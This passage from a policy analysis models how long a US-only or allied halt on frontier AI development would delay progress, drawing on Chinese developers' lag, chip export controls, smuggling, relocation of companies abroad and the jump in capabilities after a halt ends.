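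Followers also learn which goals are worth pursuing. A source in China told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek might have been working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in 2022. When an American laboratory spends billions on a new kind of model and succeeds, everyone else learns that the idea works. After a halt, Chinese companies would have to take the risk of trying new ideas themselves, and some of their expensive attempts would fail.

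### A test under way in late 2026

American companies and officials began cutting off both kinds of help in the autumn of 2026. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence shows its measures cut the data collected by distillers by 90 to 99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. The US government also restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese customers abroad.

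Ahmed reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed model releases because it has fewer advanced chips, and that the Chinese lag could widen to nine months. In the model, a follower at pace f loses 1 − f months of ground every month that American developers keep advancing. If the lag grew from six and a half months to nine in half a year, f would be about 0.6, and if that took a year, f would be about 0.8.

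This test has two flaws. Chinese developers are losing chips and model outputs at the same time, while a halt by itself would take away only new model outputs. The measures may also fail, since Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers who give Chinese customers access to Claude and sometimes sell the conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning is also less of an obstacle to copying its programming ability, because a copier can see the finished code and test it.

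### Estimating the pace from chips and algorithms

Another approach is to estimate how fast developers outside the halt would improve each ingredient of progress. The frontier's effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. If a halt left others with compute growing c-fold a year and algorithms improving a-fold, their pace would be

f = (log c + log a) / log 12.

The Institute for Progress's projection to the end of 2027 implies that the compute Chinese companies can use will grow about 1.9-fold, or 1.5-fold if new rules stop them from renting more chips abroad. The table treats these as yearly rates. It also assumes that algorithms either keep improving threefold a year or improve half as fast on a logarithmic scale, about 1.7-fold a year.

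| Yearly growth in Chinese compute | f if algorithms improve as before | f if they improve at half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 1.5-fold | 0.61 | 0.39 |

With a seven-month lag, these values give delays of between 20 and 55 months for a capability 24 months beyond the frontier. The calculation is crude. A Chinese developer could scale up its training runs faster than the national total grows by taking a larger share of it, at least for a few years. Nobody has measured how quickly algorithms would improve without American laboratories, so assuming half the old rate is arbitrary.

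ChinaTalk's estimate implies a faster pace. If the lag without American help levelled off at about 13 and a half months, every later capability would arrive that late, which for a capability two years out is equivalent to f = 0.83. But the Institute for Progress's 13-month figure comes from a compute ratio, and a fixed ratio gives a fixed lag only if the follower's compute keeps growing, and its algorithms keep improving, as fast as the leader's did. A halt could slow the improvement in algorithms.

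A remaining pace (f) of 0.5 to 0.8 seems to fit the evidence best. A value near 1 would require Chinese developers to lose almost nothing when American research stopped, but there is strong evidence of copying. A value far below 0.5 would require both slow growth in compute and a severe loss of ideas. With a seven-month lag, the 0.5 to 0.8 range implies a delay of nine to 14 months for models as good as today's best, and 15 to 38 months for a capability two years beyond them.

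### What the model leaves out

The halt would free American chips for foreign developers to rent unless the law also restricted rentals, although the rules of November 2026 limit this for Chinese developers. Ahmed cites a report that data centres in Asia have had spare capacity since the rules took effect. If the freed chips doubled the best follower's research compute, its pace would rise by about 40% under Gan's square-root rule. An f of 0.5 would become 0.71, and the delay would fall from 38 months to about 20 months.

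American models would also remain on sale during a halt as defined here, so researchers abroad could use them to write code and run experiments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that Chinese laboratories already speed up their research this way. The models would stop improving after the halt, but using them could still become cheaper. Congress could forbid such sales, at a large cost to American companies and their ordinary customers.

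The delay is harder to estimate from the old pace if AI speeds up AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems help to build their successors. Suppose that without a halt American developers would have doubled their pace after a year. In 18 months they would have reached a capability that was 24 months away at the old pace. Followers working at half the old pace would still need 62 months, so the delay would grow from 38 months to 44.

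Followers would probably get a similar boost when their own models became good enough. In the same example, it would take them 38 months to reach the point where research speeds up. If their pace then doubled as well, they would finish 12 months later, at month 50. The delay would be 32 months, less than in the original calculation. Acceleration therefore lengthens the delay if only the United States would have had it, and shortens it if followers eventually share it.

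The size of the acceleration is very uncertain. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but consider it less clear how much this will speed up AI progress. The AI Futures Project models a case in which near-superintelligent systems, each as productive as the best human researchers, enlarge the pool of research talent a thousandfold. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the systems still need chips to test their ideas. A follower with fewer chips would hit that limit sooner, which would favour a lower f.

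Foreign governments might respond to a US halt by spending more on AI. China could gather its chips into one national project, and other governments could fund developers that investors would otherwise ignore. They would have a strong motive, since a halt would give them a chance to lead for the first time. Foreign progress could also speed up as China's chip industry improved. The AI Futures Project thinks that, with mediocre enforcement of export controls, China could make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement might delay this until the late 2030s.

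This matters most for the longest delays in the model. At f = 0.25 and a seven-month lag, a capability two years out would take 124 months instead of 24, arriving in about 2037. A pace that low is unlikely to last ten years unless export controls remain strict throughout, so the 100-month delay is better read as a high-end case that requires those controls to succeed alongside the halt.

Finally, American developers might not keep up their past pace even without a halt. Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed at least one American laboratory, OpenAI, by weeks to months. If similar problems would have slowed American developers by four months over the next two years without a halt, the delay attributable to the halt would be four months shorter.

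### Published estimates and what they assume

Public arguments about slowing down usually start from the American lead, which by itself implies only a short delay. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Treating the lead as the whole delay corresponds to f = 1 in the model.

The AI Futures Project's scenario puts China three to six months behind the US through 2028. It deliberately favours China by assuming weak enforcement of chip controls and a national project that pools most of China's compute by 2027, while American compute stays divided. With a three-month lag, the model gives a delay of three months for a capability expected in two years if progress continues at the old pace, and 30 months if it continues at half that pace. The scenario assumes both countries keep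 racing, so it does not show which delay would follow a US halt.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that safety rules would barely affect the race with China, based on his estimate of what a tenfold compute advantage is worth. He calculates that if the rules added 1 to 2% to the cost of training, an American model that would have been ten times the size of China's best would instead be about 9.8 times the size. He considers chip exports a far greater threat to the American lead. His argument about safety rules does not apply to a halt, which would stop American developers from using their extra compute at the frontier at all.

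The 12-to-24-month American lead that Anthropic considers possible depends on tighter chip controls and less distillation while American companies keep advancing. A halt today would start from the current, shorter lead. If the United States built that longer lead before halting, the model would give a delay of 48 to 72 months at f = 0.5. The same controls would also reduce f, so the delay could be longer.

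ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the paper's timetable. Its author has followed AI governance since 2017 and says artificial general intelligence has always been two years away. The timetable also affects the estimated delay. If an important capability is five years beyond today's frontier rather than two, a seven-month lag and f = 0.5 give a delay of 74 months.

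Amodei writes that if slowing down bought an "extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers used that time to make AI safer, they could greatly reduce the risk. The figure is not an estimate of what a halt would achieve, and he adds that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress. Qian asked people in Washington how large an American lead would make such a slowdown comfortable, and nobody had a clear answer.

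These statements concern two different quantities, the delay to the world's frontier and the time until the United States loses its lead. A halt could delay the frontier by a year or two, and the United States could still lose its lead much earlier. With a seven-month lag and f = 0.5, the best Chinese developer would catch up with the halted US developers after 14 months and lead from then on. Someone who wants more time to make AI safe would look at the delay, while someone who fears a Chinese lead would look at the 14 months.

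In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (AI Futures Project, December 2026), Lifland argues that the American lead is far too short, because making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China. He still favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

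Lifland also models a measure milder than a halt, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model in its own AI research. He estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions and assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

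| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | About 6 months | Time for the nearest Chinese company to catch up after a US-only pause |
| Gan | 12 months | Time to catch a halted leader, for a follower six months behind (an assumption) |
| AI Futures Project | 3 to 6 months | China's lag through 2028 if it pools its compute |
| Astral Codex Ten | 1 to 2 years | Lead from a tenfold advantage in compute |
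| ChinaTalk | 13 to 14 months | China's lag if it could not follow American work |
| Anthropic | 12 to 24 months | Possible American lead by 2028 with tighter controls |
| Amodei | "An extra year or two" | Time that slowing down might buy, as a hypothetical |

None of these sources estimates how fast developers abroad would advance beyond today's frontier after an American halt, so the figures are closest to the model's results for D = 0.

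### The jump when a halt ends

A temporary halt might delay AI by much less time than the halt lasts. *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a 2023 online debate, describes this problem as a compute overhang. During a pause, chips would keep improving, companies would keep buying them, and researchers would keep finding better algorithms. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this at once, and AI would advance in one large jump, leaving less opportunity to find and fix faults in each intermediate model.

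Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made this part of her case against a pause in that debate. She assumed that countries outside a pause would continue at a steady but somewhat slower pace, which means an f slightly below 1. She also expected reckless researchers to move abroad, foreign governments to invest more, and political pressure to end the pause once others began to catch up. She did not estimate the length of the delay.

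Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a middle position the same year. He thought a US-only pause would slow AI materially, but that catch-up growth would later recover a large part of the lost ground, and he left open whether that part was 10%, 50% or 90%. He was ambivalent about pausing then because he thought a year of pause would be worth much more later.

His three figures show how much the end of a halt matters. Suppose a halt lasts two years, the best follower starts seven months behind, and f is 0.5. The follower makes 12 months of progress during the halt and ends five months beyond today's frontier. Without the halt, the frontier would have advanced 24 months.

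- If American developers recover 10% of their lost progress at once, they reach a point 2.4 months beyond today's frontier. The follower still leads, and the world is 19 months behind where it would have been.
- If they recover 50%, they are 12 months beyond today's frontier and lead again. The world is 12 months behind.
- If they recover 90%, the world is only about two and a half months behind.

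How much of the lost time developers recover depends partly on what work the law allows during the halt. Lifland's modelling suggests that postponing a single pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. A long halt would waste more effort than a six-week one, but the result suggests that a ban on large training runs achieves little if researchers can spend the time preparing the next one.

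The jump in capabilities after a halt would be smaller if the ban also covered the experiments behind better algorithms, or if full-size training resumed slowly, although Belrose doubted that governments would manage an orderly return. The jump may also be smaller than the overhang argument suggests because companies buy many of their chips expecting to train and sell stronger models. If a law blocked those models for several years, companies would probably buy fewer chips and build fewer data centres.

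Some participants in the 2023 debate thought a pause could last much longer than its supporters intended. Matthew Barnett argued that temporary bans can become permanent, and David Manheim was mostly persuaded by his claim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten was more doubtful, because cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let people train advanced models on ordinary computers. A public forecasting tool then predicted a technological singularity in 2040, and Alexander could push that date back no further than 2070, even with drastic limits on compute for everyone. A US-only halt would leave much of the world's compute outside such limits.

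## Relocation abroad, and what an allied halt would add

A halt by the United States alone would buy less time if American companies simply carried on in another country. Leahy and Alfour raise this objection against a US ban on new data centres, and it applies to a national halt too. It combines three claims:

1. A US halt would leave American chips, money and companies free to move.
2. Some country would host them.
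3. They could rebuild there fast enough to matter.

### Could American companies move?

American companies already own AI chips abroad, though nobody seems to have counted them. By one estimate, American companies own about three-quarters of the world's compute, and by another, 72% of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States. If both are right, at least 3% of the world's stock, or about 600,000 H100e, was American-owned but abroad at the end of 2025, more than sixty times the size of the cluster that trained Mistral Large 4. But the two estimates use different methods, and an error in either could be larger than the gap between them.

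A halt that covered only American territory would leave all of those chips free for frontier training. Congress could avoid this by applying the halt to American companies and their subsidiaries everywhere. A company might then move its headquarters abroad, so the law would also need to cover any company that was American on the day the halt began.

Present US export rules would do little to keep chips in the country. They require no licence for exports to Britain, France or Canada, and they require one for Malaysia only if the buyer does not have an American parent. Amazon could therefore send chips from Texas to its own site in Malaysia without a licence, though Morrison Foerster notes that the exporter would have to report the shipment.

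The November 2026 rule on remote access is a model for a stricter law. It applies worldwide, even to chips already installed abroad, and according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it makes no exception for foreign-made goods with only a little American content. The rule covers Chinese customers, but a halt could cover any training run above a size limit, which would reach developers in almost any country they moved to if they used American chips. An act of Congress would also remove WilmerHale's doubts about whether BIS may regulate remote access.

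So chips and companies would be free to move only under a carelessly written halt. Money is harder to control. American investors could back a French or Emirati developer unless the law also forbade such investment.

### Would another country take them?

Data centres in Southeast Asia took in Chinese customers after the United States restricted chip sales to China, which suggests that another country would host developers halted at home. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100e abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). That is more than its estimate for any single source of chips inside China: 904,000 H100e of domestic chips, 460,000 bought legally from foreign makers and 452,000 smuggled. The largest uncertainty in the foreign total is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links ByteDance and the American company Oracle.

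American law appeared to permit this business at the time. A country that hosted training banned by the United States would take a bigger risk. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may use import restrictions and blacklisting against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

American policy also helps equip countries where AI developers might relocate. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". In 2025 the United States planned to sell 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that these chips had half the total processing power of the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. If each chip provides 2.5 H100e and runs at 40% of peak speed,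 together they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 17 days.

### How fast could they rebuild?

A large new site takes between eight months and more than two years to bring into operation. The fastest example is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which had its first 278,000 H100e running eight months after land clearing began. Huawei's Horinger site took 20 months to open at a much smaller size, and Stargate UAE is due to be complete in early 2028.

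Chinese developers would need about 9 to 14 months after a US-only halt to match today's best American models. An American company that had to build facilities abroad first would probably not reach that level much sooner. Relocation would matter more after that, by speeding up work beyond today's frontier.

Money would not be the main obstacle. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100e, a million H100e would cost $32 billion, or about 4% of what the five American hyperscalers were projected to spend in 2026. Companies could also leave their old chips in place and send new purchases abroad. If the total stock keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, chips bought in the latest year make up 60% of it.

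They would then run short of buildings and electricity. On these figures, the world added roughly 30 million H100e in 2026. At Colossus 2's efficiency, those chips would need about 25 gigawatts, while Europe was expected to have around 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of the year.

The usual reply to the relocation objection is that no other place now matches the United States. It has most of the chips and most of the people who have trained the strongest models, and the Council on Foreign Relations found in December 2025 that American cloud companies were investing about seven times as much as their Chinese competitors. This is a good reason to think relocation could replace only a small part of American research in the first two years, but a weaker one over five years or more, because relocation would move the chips, money and staff that make up the American lead.

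### Allies that could host data centres

If American companies relocated, they would most likely go to Britain, France, Canada or the Gulf states, and each could prevent this by adopting the same ban. Britain could stop Google DeepMind's London researchers from training a frontier model for a new employer. France could stop Mistral and bar frontier training from its planned data centres. Canada could stop Cohere and close off the destination nearest to Silicon Valley. The Gulf states matter mostly because of the large sites they are building.

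A halt in these countries would hardly change when someone matched today's frontier. Mistral is about a year behind it and Chinese developers about seven months, so a Chinese company would probably get there first. The host countries could, however, keep American chips and staff from speeding up development after that.

For Chinese developers, Malaysia and its neighbours matter more than any of these four. The million or so H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad make up over a fifth of the compute they can use. Losing them would slow Chinese research by about 12% if the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes. The Malaysian government could shut down an operator that ignored the new American licence requirement.

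The more countries joined the halt, the more any country that still allowed training could charge AI companies. The last such country might attract every company that wanted to keep training, and it would have to weigh that income against American sanctions.

### Allies that make the hardware

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could go further by refusing to sell new hardware to anyone outside the halt. A country that stayed out as a refuge would then have only the chips already on its territory.

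American law already covers most of the chips themselves, so these allies could add better enforcement and control over memory and machines. Taiwan could check more closely who is behind an order, since Huawei has already got round the controls at TSMC. South Korea could trace high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggled memory, which it calls highly speculative, on unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung chips. A government with access to the companies' records could make a much more accurate estimate.

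Allied machine makers also sell China tools that export controls do not cover. Huawei plans to make AI chips from 2030 by stacking two layers of processor, which would partly make up for its coarser manufacturing. The layers must be bonded with great precision, and the leading bonding machines come from Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria. According to Epoch AI, China accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first six months. A ban on these machines would have little effect on Chinese output in the next two years but could reduce it in the 2030s. It would also need the cooperation of Austria, which is rarely listed among the chip powers.

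### A hardware cut-off for China

Suppose every supplier country stopped selling chips, memory and chipmaking machines to China on 1 January 2027, and the cut-off worked perfectly for two years. The following assumptions give a rough estimate of China's compute at the end of 2028.

- China starts with 3.6 million H100e on its own territory. This is the Institute for Progress's October 2026 figure of 4.6 million, less the 1 million rented abroad.
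- Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM add 0.35 million H100e in 2027 and 1 million in 2028. The 2028 figure is Epoch AI's forecast, and the 2027 figure is an interpolation between it and the 0.12 million for 2026.
- Huawei goes on making 750,000 chips a year with slower Chinese memory, at half an H100e each.
- Other Chinese designers add half as much as Huawei does with HBM, because Epoch AI expects them to get 30 to 35% of the output of CXMT, China's main memory maker.
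- No chips fail or retire, and Chinese factories keep running without new foreign machines.

Two alternatives show what the cut-off would change. In the first, smugglers keep bringing in 480,000 H100e a year, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, and China admits some H200 chips that it has so far kept out. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 of these were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. In the second, Washington allows the exports that the Council on Foreign Relations modelled, three million H200s in the first year and 4.5 million in the second, and smuggling stops because it is no longer profitable.

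| Million H100e in China | Cut-off | Present leaks continue | Large legal exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start of 2027 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Huawei chips with slower memory | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Other Chinese designers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Smuggled chips | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Legal imports | 0 | 0.6 | 7.5 |
| Stock at the end of 2028 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 13.9 |
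| Average growth per year | 1.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.0-fold |

The cut-off leaves China with 20% less compute than it would have if current leaks continued, and less than half of what large legal exports would give it. The second comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the January 2026 rule limits shipments to China to half the quantity sent to American customers. Sending China three million H200s would require sending six million to American customers, more than the 5.9 million AI chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make for the whole world in 2026.

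Legal imports had already stopped by the time such a cut-off would begin. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then ended the shipments. Nvidia did not explain why or say whether the stop was permanent.

China's compute still grows under the cut-off, because chips keep working after their maker stops selling them. Chinese companies can provide the electricity and cooling that data centres need themselves, but repairs are a bigger worry. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips. If 5% of the original stock failed each year, China would have about 0.35 million fewer H100e at the end of 2028.

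A tenth of the starting stock, working together, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days. Chinese researchers could also keep finding better algorithms, so a cut-off slows the growth of China's research but cannot stop it. By the formula from the previous section, if China never obtained another chip and algorithms still improved threefold a year, its developers would advance at about 44% of the frontier's old pace, or 22% if algorithms improved at half that rate.

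### Why a cut-off might achieve less

Chinese factories could replace foreign chips sooner than expected. According to TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), domestic products were on track to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. That share reflects how few foreign chips China could buy, or would let in, as much as how many chips China made.

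Evidence about factory capacity is more worrying for the supplier countries. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions of pieces of silicon a year. Huawei's newest chips need two pieces each, so twenty million would be enough for ten million chips, or about 5 million H100e. The shortage of HBM prevents this for now. If Chinese memory makers ended the shortage quickly, output could be several times what the example assumes.

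They probably will not do so within two years. CEIAS, a European research institute that studies Asia, estimates that CXMT is three to four years behind the world's leading memory makers and that Chinese processor manufacturing is three to five years behind TSMC. Chinese engineers have reportedly built partial prototypes of the most advanced lithography machines, but these are most likely far from reliable.

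In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, two to three times all the computing power China would have at the end of 2028 under the cut-off. The supplier countries would therefore gain most of their advantage in the first few years.

Smuggling would probably not stop. It tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, partly because tighter controls made it more profitable. If the cut-off doubled it to 960,000 a year, China would end 2028 with about 8.3 million H100e, slightly more than if present leaks had continued.

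Some allies might also decline to join, since a supplier that stayed out could take the sales the others gave up, and China could threaten to withhold rare earths from those that took part. A supplier's refusal would matter most if no one else outside the halt sold the same product. If South Korea kept selling HBM, for example, Huawei could make far more chips whatever the Dutch did.

### Three halts compared

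The delay formula from the previous section turns these differences into rough times, using a lag of seven months and the remaining pace, f, of developers outside the halt. For the US-only halt, f is 0.5 to 0.8, as before. For the two allied halts, f comes from the growth rates in the cut-off example, with algorithms improving either threefold or 1.7-fold a year. The halt with host countries assumes compute grows 1.5-fold, because Chinese companies could no longer rent chips abroad but smuggling would continue. Adding the suppliers to the halt reduces that growth to 1.3-fold. All results are illustrative ranges, with f rounded to the nearest 0.05.

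| Halt | Remaining pace (f) | Delay for models as good as today's best | Delay for a capability two years beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 0.5 to 0.8 | 9 to 14 months | 15 to 38 months |
| United States and hosts, including Malaysia | 0.4 to 0.6 | 12 to 18 months | 28 to 54 months |
| United States, hosts and suppliers | 0.35 to 0.55 | 13 to 20 months | 32 to 65 months |

The hosts appear to add more than the suppliers, partly because American export controls already do much of what a hardware cut-off would do. On these figures, the suppliers add about 4 to 11 months for a capability two years out. If the United States would otherwise have allowed the large exports in the example, the cut-off would add 12 to 27 months, but the United States could get most of that gain alone by refusing to license the exports. Similarly, the hosts would add less if the November rule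 on remote access already worked well without their help.

The ranges overlap because nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve without American laboratories, and this uncertainty affects the estimates more than which allies join. The longest delays are also the least reliable. For example, a pace of 0.35 would put the capability seven years away, in 2034, and China could be making many more chips of its own by then.
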